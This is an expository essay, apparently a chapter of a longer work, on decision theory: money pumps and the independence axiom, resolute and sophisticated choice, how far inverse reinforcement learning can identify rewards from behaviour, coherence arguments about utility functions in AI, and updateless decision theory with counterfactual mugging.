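If an agent's choices in the three trees don't match, someone might be able to exploit her with a money pump. Gustafsson defines a money pump as a situation in which an otherwise rational agent pays for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what choices she would face. We'll assume that the agent in his example would pay $1,000 to act on either of her two preferences.

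1. She starts with a ticket that pays $1 million if a die lands on 1, 2, 3 or 4.
2. For $1,000, a broker offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her a coin flip for $3 million on the same numbers. She prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, so she pays.
3. The broker rolls the die. On a 5 or 6 she gets nothing and has lost $1,000.
4. On any other number she now has a coin flip for $3 million. The broker offers her $1 million instead, for another $1,000. She prefers the certain million, so she pays again.

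She ends up with either $998,000 or a loss of $1,000. If she had kept her first ticket, she would have had $1 million or nothing, so she is worse off whatever the die shows.

This pump works only if she fails to look ahead. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will do at later nodes and takes those choices as given. She knows she would swap back in step 4, so she keeps her first ticket.

The broker can still make money from a sophisticated chooser. Suppose she already has the ticket for the coin flip, and the broker announces that if the die lands on 1, 2, 3 or 4, he will offer her $1 million in place of the flip. She knows that she would accept, so before the roll, the offer turns her 1/3 chance of $3 million into a 2/3 chance of $1 million, which she considers worse. She therefore pays the broker $1,000 not to make the offer, even though she could have kept her ticket for free by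 turning the offer down.

*On The Independence Axiom* claims that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps, because they never make a plan that they later abandon. It concedes that they may settle for a plan worse than another they could see from the start. That is what happens here, and it meets Gustafsson's definition of a money pump.

Allais's choices need a different tree. Most people choose A (a certain million) over B, and D (a 10% chance of 5 million) over C. We can't infer from these preferences how someone would make the corresponding bare choice, between a certain million and a 10/11 chance of 5 million. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, avoids this problem by starting the tree with a coin toss. Someone with the usual preferences chooses between A and B on heads, and between C and D on tails.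 Suppose A and D each cost €1,000 extra. She would pay for A on heads and for D on tails. But an even mix of A and D gives exactly the same chances as an even mix of B and C, as we saw, so she has paid €1,000 for a lottery she could have had for nothing.

### Treating the plan as one choice

McClennen's answer to these arguments is *resolute choice*. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, describes how it works. The agent lists all the plans available in the tree, works out the lottery that each plan leads to, chooses the best lottery, and follows the plan that leads to it to the end.

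Suppose the agent with the coin-flip ticket does this. She has three plans:

| Plan | Resulting lottery |
|---|---|
| Keep the ticket and refuse the later offer | 1/3 chance of $3 million |
| Keep the ticket and accept the later offer | 2/3 chance of $1 million |
| Pay the broker not to make the offer | 1/3 chance of $3 million, minus $1,000 |

She picks the first plan. If the die lands on 3 and the broker offers her $1 million, she refuses, so the broker earns nothing. She would have taken the million if she had faced that choice on its own. In the other version of the pump, she pays $1,000 for the coin-flip ticket, which she prefers even at that price, and refuses to swap it back. With Allais's preferences, she never plans to pay for both A and D, because choosing B and C gives her the same lottery for free.

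The resolute chooser treats the late choice like the early one. She keeps Hammond's consequentialism, because she gets the same lottery however we arrange the tree, but gives up consistency. The sophisticated chooser treats the late choice like the bare one, so she keeps consistency but gives up consequentialism. Many later writers, including Wakker, use "consequentialism" for the premise that Hammond calls consistency, so they describe resolute choice as giving up consequentialism. Unlike an updateless agent, a resolute chooser may update her beliefs when the die lands, as long as she carries out her plan.

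### Branches that did not occur

Machina's example of a mother with one treat suggests why someone who has rolled a 3 should care that she could have rolled a 5. The mother wants to be fair, so before tossing a coin, she announces that Abbie will get the treat on heads and Ben on tails. The coin lands heads. Ben points out that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abbie the treat, and asks her to toss again.

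If only the remaining options mattered, Ben would be right, and the mother would have the same reason to toss again after every result. But if she also counts the chance Ben had of winning, giving the treat to Abbie completes a fair draw. Tossing again after heads would give Ben a 3/4 chance overall. According to Wakker, after heads the mother prefers giving the treat to Abbie to tossing again, and prefers tossing again to giving it to Ben.

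On Machina's view, preferences about risk can work the same way. The agent who rolls a 3 compares her options as parts of the gamble she originally accepted, including the 1/3 chance of nothing that she has already avoided. Refusing the million gives the whole gamble a 1/3 chance of $3 million, and she prefers that to the gamble in which she takes the million.

This makes it harder to infer her preferences from what she does. In Wakker's example, a fair coin decides which menu an agent gets. On heads she can have an even chance of $112, an even chance of $100, or $40 for certain. On tails she can have an even chance of $100 or $40 for certain. The table shows how she values each plan under rank-dependent utility, with typical estimates of how people value money and distort probabilities:

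| On heads | On tails | Value of plan |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $112 | Even chance of $100 | 26.0 |
| $40 | $40 | 25.7 |
| Even chance of $112 | $40 | 25.6 |
| Even chance of $100 | Even chance of $100 | 24.2 |
| Even chance of $100 | $40 | 23.9 |
| $40 | Even chance of $100 | 23.9 |

If the coin lands heads, she takes the chance of $112. To find out how she ranks the other two options, we could run the problem again without the $112. Her best plan would then be to take $40 on both sides. If we also removed the $40 from the tails menu, her best plan would be to gamble on both sides, so on heads she would take the chance of $100. Her choice on heads between $40 and the chance of $100 therefore depends on what we would have offered her on tails.

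Wakker proves that a resolute chooser acts at each node as if she valued each option by the best complete plan that includes it. Others had held her plan for the counterfactual branch fixed, but that makes the value of the $40 depend on whether the $112 is available. With Wakker's method, her choices at one node fit a single ranking as long as the other branches stay the same. An observer who doesn't know what those branches contain could still mistake her for someone whose preferences had changed.

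### Objections to resolute choice

*Money-Pump Arguments* relies on a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, which rules out resolute choice. Under this principle, whether an option is rational at a node depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach. Once the die has landed on 3, the other numbers can't affect what a resolute chooser gets, yet between $1 million and a coin flip she picks the one she likes less when she considers them on their own. Machina would reply that her preference between the two on their own is about a different gamble, so it shouldn't guide her here. The money pump can't settle this disagreement because it relies on separability, which a resolute chooser rejects.

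Hammond calls his consistency premise "almost tautological" because an agent at a node does whatever she chooses when she gets there, and an earlier plan doesn't bind her unless it changes what she cares about. If she cares about keeping a resolution, he would make that part of the outcome. "A coin flip, having kept my word" would then be a different outcome from "a coin flip", and refusing the million might no longer violate independence.

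Gustafsson sets tighter limits on redescribing outcomes. He treats two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could prefer one to the other, since otherwise an agent could excuse any choice by describing its outcome in more detail. He also argues that it is irrational to care whether one could have had the same thing for free. So, on his view, a person who pays for something they could have had for free can't defend the choice as rational by saying that the outcome differs from buying the same thing when no free option was available.

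Resolute choice may also be hard to carry out. In 1956 the economist Robert Strotz, writing about choices without uncertainty, suggested that an agent can't stick to such a plan without a device that commits her to it. McClennen and Machina argue that she can. Wakker objects that resolute choice is intractable, because a decision today depends on everything that might have happened but didn't. Machina answers that the agent can ignore distant events whose influence has faded.

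Resolve may also protect preferences that seem irrational for other reasons. An agent with cyclic preferences can avoid a money pump by planning to stop trading before she completes the cycle. If avoiding money pumps were enough to make preferences rational, hers would be rational too. A defender of resolute choice can reply that she has no best plan to stick to, because for each of A, B and C she prefers one of the others. But Gustafsson describes a rule that would let her accept A, B or C while rejecting a version of A that costs more. With that rule and enough resolve, she could pick one of the three and keep it. A defender of transitivity therefore needs some other argument against her preferences.

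### Consistency with a plan, without independence

Hammond's theorem shows that an agent who follows her plans *and* judges each choice only by what is still possible must satisfy independence. *On The Independence Axiom* accepts the theorem but argues that people are wrong to conclude from it that she needs independence to avoid exploitation. According to the essay, following her plans is enough, and it is not irrational to keep a commitment that was best overall when she made it but now leaves her worse off.

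The logical point is right, but following a plan protects an agent only if the plan is good. Someone who ranked a lottery above the same lottery with an extra $1,000 could follow her plan and still lose money. The resolute chooser avoids the broker's money pumps because she both ranks complete plans in a way that respects dominance and sticks to the plan she picks.

The essay's own example of a resolute agent is less convincing. This agent maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth, so she uses a logarithmic utility function when gains multiply her wealth and a linear one when they add to it. The essay treats this change as a violation of independence. But as long as gains multiply her wealth, she ranks lotteries by the expected logarithm of her wealth, which satisfies independence.

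The philosopher Brian Weatherson defends a requirement that doesn't depend on money pumps. His Single Choice Principle applies to decision trees in which the agent has only one real choice, such as the late choice. Under this principle, if an agent can rationally decide in advance to take the coin flip when the die lands on 1, 2, 3 or 4, it must also be rational to take the flip after the die lands on one of those numbers. He argues that "What should I do if this happens?" and "This has happened, so what should I do?" are the same question.

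Weatherson uses the principle against Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which lets an agent give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. He argues that the principle rules out this extra weight and leaves ordinary expected utility. He accepts that an agent who violates the principle need not face a money pump or a certain loss, so he charges the agent with inconsistency instead.

A resolute chooser takes the coin flip both before and after the roll, so her plan and her action agree. But she lets her earlier answer settle the later question. In her view, the earlier question is about the whole gamble, including the branch in which she gets nothing, and the later one is only about what remains. If these are different questions, what she would pick in the bare choice doesn't tell her what to plan, and the principle gives her no reason to accept independence.

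## From 2000: inferring a utility function from one observed policy

The neighbour who watches the walker leave home each morning can ask which utilities would make her behaviour sensible. Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a score that its designers specify. Inverse reinforcement learning works out the score from the behaviour.

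Economists study the same problem under the name "dynamic discrete choice". Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find the same difficulty in each: many utility functions fit the same behaviour. They also explain why an observer might want the utilities instead of just copying the behaviour. For example, Denmark's taxes on new cars have long been very high and have varied little, so past behaviour alone couldn't show what drivers would do under a lower tax. Economists instead estimated drivers' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then calculated what people with those preferences would do under other taxes.

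### Markov decision processes

Both fields model the agent with a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some situation s and takes an action a. It receives a numerical reward r(s, a) and moves to a new situation with probabilities that depend only on s and a. (The usual term for a situation is "state", but we have been using that word for complete ways the world might be.) A policy assigns an action to every situation.

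The agent wants to maximise the expected value of

r(s₀, a₀) + γ · r(s₁, a₁) + γ² · r(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, determines how much the agent cares about later rewards. This sum is the agent's utility function, and it applies to whole histories. The observer usually knows everything about the problem except the rewards. He also starts by assuming that the agent maximises an expected utility of this form.

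### A cat with two rooms

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they describe all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. A policy is optimal if and only if the agent could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate this condition for rewards that depend only on the situation. For every action a,

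(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each situation, and the matrices P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between situations under the policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the expected total reward of following the policy from each situation. The condition therefore requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to situations at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. A reward of zero everywhere makes both sides zero, so it fits every policy.

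Suppose a cat has a cold room and a warm room, and at each step it either stays where it is or moves to the other room. We observe that it always leaves the cold room and always stays in the warm one, and we know its discount factor is 0.9. Staying in the warm room forever is worth 10 · R(warm), because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Starting in the cold room and then moving is worth R(cold) + 9 · R(warm). The cat's policy is optimal if the first total is at least as large as the second, which means R(warm) ≥ R(cold).

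Rewards of 1 for the warm room and 0 for the cold one satisfy this condition, as do 100 and 7, or 0 and 0. But if we exclude constant rewards, all the solutions are the same apart from the choice of zero and unit. The cat would have failed the test if it had always stayed in whichever room it was in, because we would need R(warm) ≥ R(cold) and R(cold) ≥ R(warm), which only constant rewards satisfy. It would also have failed if it had changed rooms at every step, for the same reason.

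We learn much less if rewards can also depend on actions. Suppose the warm room is worth 1 per step and the cold room 0, but moving takes the cat effort that lowers its reward by c. From the cold room, moving loses c now and gains 9 in later rewards, while staying there for good is worth 0. The observed policy is therefore optimal for any c from 0 to 9, so we can't tell whether moving is effortless or as bad as nine steps of warmth are good. The effort of moving would also explain a cat that stayed in whichever room it was in, since that policy is optimal for any c of 9 or more.

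### What random choices reveal

We can infer only inequalities from an agent that always takes the best action. If an agent sometimes takes worse actions, but takes better ones more often, we can also use its choice frequencies to infer how much better they are. We used the same idea to fit utilities to language models' answers.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent of this kind. In addition to its rewards, the agent gets a bonus for spreading its choices over different actions, with a weight λ. Its best policy is then to take each action with probability

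π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)

where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and V(s) is the total value of being in situation s.

Suppose we know all these probabilities exactly. Cao and colleagues prove that we can still choose any values we like for the situations. For every choice of values v, exactly one reward function fits both v and the policy:

r(s, a) = λ · log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (expected v of the next situation)

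With n situations and k actions, there are n · k rewards to find. The probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so the policy gives us only n · (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n numbers undetermined.

Suppose our cat now moves out of the cold room 80% of the time and stays in the warm room 80% of the time, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The table shows three of the reward functions that fit this behavior, with the reward for staying in the cold room set at 0. The last column shows how often the cat would leave the cold room if it had the same rewards but ignored the future (γ = 0).

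| What the cat cares about | Cold, stay | Cold, move | Warm, stay | Warm, move | Leaves cold room if γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action itself | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 80% |
| Only the room | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 50% |
| The room, but dislikes going there | 0 | −0.41 | 1.59 | 2.00 | 40% |

We can turn the top row into the bottom row by subtracting 1.8 from the cat's reward whenever it ends a step in the warm room, and adding 2 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 2 one step later is worth exactly 1.8 now, so the two amounts cancel and never give the cat a reason to act differently. Computer scientists call this kind of change "potential shaping".

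*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to economics work from 2002 and stresses that the ambiguity comes from the model, not from any particular estimation method. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to problems with infinitely many situations and actions. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping, by changes to rewards the agent has no chance of encountering, or by both.

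### Identifying rewards from one policy

If we know more about the form of the rewards, one policy can be enough. Suppose we know that the cat cares only about which room it is in. Of all the reward functions that fit, only the one in the middle row of the table has this form, so the warm room must be worth 1.54 more than the cold one. We can also test this assumption. If the cat left the cold room 80% of the time but stayed in the warm room only 60% of the time, no rewards of this form would fit.

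This works for the cat because its actions affect where it ends up. The general condition is that the agent's choice of action affects the expected value, at the next step, of every quantity that isn't constant.

A deadline can help too. Suppose the cat knows it will leave the two rooms after two steps, and it doesn't care what happens afterwards. On the last step, its choices depend only on immediate rewards, so they show how much it likes moving and staying in each room. On the step before, its choices also depend on where it will be for the last step, so they show how much more it values one room than the other. Together, these choices identify all its rewards apart from a constant. Extending work by Kim and others, Cao and colleagues prove this for a wide class of problems. They assume that the rewards don't change over time, that the observer knows the value of each final situation,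 that the agent can reach every situation in the same number of steps, and that different sequences of actions divide its time between situations in sufficiently different ways.

In these cases, a single policy gives us enough information because it contains choices we can compare. The cat's choice with two steps left involves the same rewards as its choice with one step left.

### Several environments or discount rates

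We can also watch agents with the same rewards under different conditions. In the table, the three cats would behave differently from one another if they ignored the future, so watching two cats with the same rewards, one that cares about the future and one that ignores it, would tell us what those rewards are.

Cao and colleagues give a general condition for identifying rewards from two agents whose discount factors or environments differ. Potential shaping in one agent's problem must never change the rewards in exactly the same way as potential shaping in the other's, unless at least one of the two potentials is constant. If this condition holds, the observer can either identify the rewards up to an additive constant or find that no reward function fits both agents. λ, which the observer is assumed to know, fixes the scale of the rewards.

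Two policies can therefore contradict each other, even if each fits some reward function on its own. In our example, a cat that ignored the future would have to stay in the warm room exactly as often as it left the cold one. If it left the cold room 40% of the time but stayed in the warm room 70% of the time, it couldn't have the same rewards as the cat we first observed.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) make this condition easier to check. They combine the two agents' discount factors and transition probabilities in a matrix with two columns for each situation. The observer can identify the rewards, up to a constant, if and only if the matrix's rank is one less than its number of columns. The cat's matrix has four columns. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0, its rank is 3, so the condition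 holds.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that some differences in rewards can't be detected, however many agents we observe. This happens if the problem includes something that changes independently of the agent and everything else, such as the weather on the walker's route. We could add 5 to her reward on every dry day without changing any of her choices, because she can't make a dry day more likely. Watching her, or people with the same rewards in other climates, will never show how much she enjoys dry weather for its own sake. To learn that, we would have to see her choose between climates.

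An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need the exact rewards. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which any rewards that fit two agents also produce the right policy in a third environment. Rawat and Rust describe a practical example, in which researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The routes it recommended were 16–24% better by the researchers' measure of quality.

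### Designing the experiments

Amin and Singh show how few experiments an observer needs if he can design the environments himself. They return to an agent that always takes a best action, and assume that its rewards depend only on the situation. Suppose there are 100 situations:

1. The observer divides them into pairs and lets the agent choose which situation in each pair to stay in. This leaves 50 candidates for the best situation. After seven experiments, he has found the best one, and another seven find the worst.
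2. He then builds an environment in which the agent, in each of the other 98 situations, can stay there for good or accept a gamble that sends it permanently to the best or the worst situation. He adjusts the chances separately for each situation and repeats the experiment.

The second stage uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard gamble, but each policy gives the answers to 98 questions at once. Ten rounds are enough to estimate each reward to within a thousandth, as with a single standard gamble, so the whole procedure takes 24 experiments. In general, the number of experiments grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of situations to the margin of error. This method determines the rewards except for their zero and unit, unless the agent is indifferent between all situations.

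Real observers have less control, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only put up walls in a maze. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. It might value only x, or it might also value square y, but less. The experimenter then puts up walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is four. If the agent goes to y, it must value y too. With a discount factor of 0.8, and ignoring rewards on the way, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of what x is worth.

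They tested this approach in simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the many methods they tried misjudged at least one square's value by more than 5 on average. The estimates improved when they used several mazes and chose each one to rule out as many reward functions as possible.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to rule out rewards that lead to the wrong behaviour in another. In its example, two grids contain the same kinds of squares in different layouts. A learner taught in one grid finds rewards that work in both, but one taught in the other may not.

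*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for games in which one player responds to another. It shows that an observer who sees only one fixed pair of policies may be unable to identify the responding player's rewards, or even to find rewards that reliably predict how that player would respond to other policies.

When several reward functions fit the behaviour, researchers often add a rule for choosing one. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for rewards with a simple structure, such as ones that are mostly zero. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule, which gives the estimation a well-defined target. But such a rule may not select the agent's actual rewards.

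### Assuming that the agent is rational

All these methods assume we know how the agent turns its rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if we don't. They describe an agent by its reward function and its planner, which maps any reward function to a policy. A perfectly rational agent's planner produces the best policy for its rewards, while a person's planner includes all her biases and mistakes.

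We observe only the policy, and any reward function fits it if we choose the right planner. The cat that moves to the warm room and stays there might be any of these:

- a cat that wants nothing, with a planner that produces this policy whatever its rewards are
- a cat that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what we see it do
- a cat that always takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and gets −1 for doing exactly what we see it do

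In every environment, a rational cat that likes warmth behaves just like a perfectly irrational cat that hates it, so the experiments that Amin and Singh propose couldn't tell them apart.

We can't rule out the strange explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to produce the policy, and the three above contain little else, so they are among the simplest. A realistic account of human biases would probably be longer. Reversing both the planner and the rewards adds almost nothing to the length, so the explanation that the cat hates warmth is about as simple as the explanation that it loves warmth.

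This part of the argument isn't fully formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one. But their basic point doesn't depend on the choice of language. An observer has to assume something about how rational the agent is, and can't infer this from the agent's behaviour alone.

In practice, the assumption will always be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no simple model can fully capture how people's preferences relate to their behaviour. They therefore develop tools for working out how much error in the model an inference can tolerate.

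### Coherence arguments

A case like the cat that gets a reward for whatever it does also comes up in the debate about whether advanced AI systems would act as if they had utility functions. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) argues that they would, at least if they avoid certain kinds of waste.

In one of its examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples for nothing. No consistent values could explain these trades, because the first makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples, and the second only if it is worth at most 2.

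Another example concerns Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. Suppose he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life, and turns down a dialysis machine that costs $100,000 and would save three. By choosing the machine instead, he would save two more lives and have $900,000 left over. If he can't save more lives by moving money around like this, his decisions fit a consistent price per life, apart from complications with options too large for his remaining money. The price may not be unique. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has none in between, any price in that range fits.

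Robert might approve his whole budget in one decision, and we could still find it incoherent. The budget contains many smaller decisions that all trade money for lives, so we can compare them. But we have to know that he cares only about the number of lives he saves. If he has a special reason to save the child who needs the liver, the transplant may not be a mistake.

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah generalised this objection, arguing that any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that we can always choose a utility function that ranks the agent's actual history above every other. Alice's trades are optimal if she most wants to make exactly those trades. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that only twitches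 on the ground. Its utility function could be 1 if it does what it in fact does in each situation, and 0 otherwise.

Shah concluded that having a utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed in any ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that his argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

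### A toy coherence theorem

Shah's argument works because it allows utility to depend on everything the agent does along the way. A "toy" coherence theorem from 2024 shows what happens if utility depends only on where the agent ends up. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, and each action has a single, known result. After the last step, it receives its only reward, a value v determined solely by its final situation.

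If v is the same for every final situation, all policies are optimal. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only in this trivial case.

Its main example is our stay-at-home cat in a larger house. Suppose the cat can go from any room to any other in one step, but always stays where it is. Take any two rooms, such as the kitchen and the study:

1. If the cat starts in the kitchen, it ends up in the kitchen, although it could have ended up in the study. So if its policy is optimal, v(kitchen) ≥ v(study).
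2. If it starts in the study, it ends up in the study, although it could have ended up in the kitchen. So v(study) ≥ v(kitchen).
3. The two rooms must therefore have the same value. Since we could have picked any two rooms, all the rooms must have the same value.

For other policies, we make the same comparisons wherever the agent has a choice. The final situation the policy leads to must be worth at least as much as every other final situation the agent could still have reached. If chains of these comparisons connect every final situation to every other in both directions, the values must all be equal. Otherwise, some unequal values also fit.

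The cat's one policy contains many choices that we can compare, because the possible outcomes are the same from every starting room. In a house with ten rooms, the cat compares each of the 45 pairs of rooms twice, with opposite results. If each starting room led to a separate set of outcomes, no choices could conflict. Any policy would then be optimal under a utility function that gives 1 to every outcome the policy leads to and 0 to all the others.

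Policies that fail this test can be rare, even when every room leads to every other. With ten rooms and one step, there are 10¹⁰ policies. Only about 0.04% of them fail, those in which no two starting rooms lead to the same room. Under any other policy, there is at least one room where the cat never ends up, so the policy is optimal if that room is worth 0 and all the others are worth 1. This explanation requires the cat to be indifferent between nine of the ten rooms. If we don't allow ties for the best outcome, only ten policies pass, each of which leads to one favourite room from everywhere.

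The theorem also requires the policy to be optimal from every starting room. If the cat always starts in the kitchen, a simple preference for the kitchen explains why it stays there. What it would do in the study matters only if we count choices it never has to make.

The theorem doesn't contradict Shah. If we allow rewards at every step, we can again make any policy optimal by rewarding whatever the agent does, just as a large enough penalty for moving explained the cat that stayed in both rooms. The theorem adds that coherence does constrain an agent that cares only about distant results. Whether a given agent is like that is a separate question. Training an AI system by scoring its final results might make it care about them, but that wouldn't follow from the theorem.

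The theorem also leaves out uncertainty. Since every action has a known result, the cat's choices can show at most how it ranks the rooms. Extending the proof to actions with random results would be fairly easy, but the proof fails if the agent doesn't know which situation it is in. The theorem doesn't support the independence axiom either. Someone with Allais's preferences would pass this test, since she always takes the larger of two guaranteed sums.

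## 2009: updateless agents choose a whole policy at once

The cat's policy summarized many decisions, which an observer could compare. An updateless agent instead makes one decision, from the standpoint it had before observing anything, and its later actions only carry out that decision.

Theorists developed this idea in 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had started that February. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov posted a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging on 19 March, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer, published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August. Dai's post didn't use the word "updateless", but readers later called his proposal updateless decision theory (UDT).

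### Ranking complete policies

Dai describes an AI's decision algorithm, which takes all the AI's memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. To choose the output, the algorithm considers every world the AI cares about, including worlds where the AI never receives this input, and gives each one the weight it had at the start. Most theories would instead have the AI update first, by discarding the possibilities that its input rules out, and then pick the best action for those that remain.

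In Dai's 2009 version, the algorithm picks an output only for the input it has received. In 2010 he revised it to choose the outputs for all possible inputs together. The change matters when the best output for one input depends on the output for another. Suppose two copies of an agent receive the inputs "1" and "2". Each must answer "yes" or "no", and they win a prize only if their answers differ. Neither answer is best for either input by itself, but two of the four possible policies win.

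McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the revised version formally. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the algorithm calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

Here E is a complete account of how things turn out, M(f, E) is the probability the agent assigns to E if it implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The algorithm finds the mapping f* with the highest expected utility, and when it receives an input X, it returns f*(X). The search for f* does not depend on X. As McAllister notes, an algorithm that stores f* never needs to calculate expected utility again.

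We have been calling a mapping of this kind a policy. The walker's best policy was to follow the forecast, and a walker who updates would do the same. After a "rainy" forecast, she gives rain a probability of 3/4, so taking the umbrella is worth 3/4 and leaving it is worth 1/4. After a "sunny" one, leaving it is worth 5/6.

An updateless agent still responds to what it observes. In one of Dai's examples, an agent watches someone draw balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white. Before each draw, it states a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball is drawn and 3/8 after two. Bayesian updating gives the same numbers, but the updateless agent finds them by comparing complete rules for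 turning past draws into predictions.

The two approaches can come apart when the result on one branch depends on what the agent would do on another.

### Counterfactual mugging

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, an honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The agent first hears about the game when Omega tells her that the coin has landed tails, so she could not have signed a contract in advance. She will never meet Omega again.

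| Policy | Gain on tails | Gain on heads | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the reward is Z dollars, a policy of paying has an expected gain of (Z − 100)/2 dollars. For an agent whose utility is proportional to money, paying is therefore the better policy before the toss whenever Z is more than 100. But once she has seen tails, she can only keep her $100 or give it up for nothing, whatever the size of Z.

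Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory by what it would be evidence for. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that agents who follow either theory refuse to pay once they have seen tails, although they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay before the coin was tossed. An updateless agent pays because she still gives heads its original weight of one half. A resolute chooser would also pay if she had planned to, but Nesov's agent never made a plan. The updateless agent follows the policy she would have chosen if she had considered the problem in advance.

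Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. Suppose Omega predicts payment with probability q if she would pay and r if she wouldn't. Then paying is better when (q − r) · Z is more than $100. If the reward Z is $10,000, q only has to exceed r by more than one percentage point.

### Disagreement about paying

One commenter defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega had said, "I would have given you $10,000, but you would have refused to pay." Anyone would then wish they were the sort of person who pays. Heads and tails are equally likely before the toss, so it is worth being that sort of person, which means paying when the coin lands tails. Another commenter objected that the coin has already landed, so paying now can't raise the chance of getting $10,000.

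In June 2009, a sceptic made this objection more precise in the comments on another of Dai's posts, *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*. Before the toss, the task is to write a program knowing that printing "1" has equal chances of gaining $10,000 and losing $100. After tails, the task is to write a program knowing that printing "1" just loses $100. The sceptic saw no reason to expect one program to be best for both tasks. Nesov replied that before the toss we can already write any program we would want after it, by putting that program in a clause that takes effect on tails.

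Nesov is right that an agent who chooses a policy loses no flexibility. But an agent who has seen tails knows that her clause will cost her $100, and he gives her no reason to care about what she would have gained on heads. Machina and Gustafsson had the same disagreement over branches that did not occur.

A small change to the game makes refusing look worse. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who always pays gains $9,900 either way. An agent who updates on the result sees that her payment can't affect the reward, so she always refuses and gains nothing. We can tell that always paying leaves her richer without knowing her utilities or the probability of heads.

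In the original game, an updateless agent's decision can depend on possibilities she can see aren't real. One commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would *refuse* to pay Omega. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. The policy of paying has an expected gain of $4,950 · (1 − p), and the policy of refusing has one of $10,000 · p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33, so if p is 0.4, an updateless agent refuses to pay even after watching Omega step out of the box.

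### From a utility function to a policy, and back

These calculations all start with a given utility function. In Dai's version of the game, the agent starts with $100 and her utility is the number of dollars she has. Dai swaps heads and tails, but using Nesov's coin, an agent who pays ends up with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050, while one who refuses keeps her $100. Dai calculates the policy from the utility function, but elicitation would have to infer the utility function from the policy.

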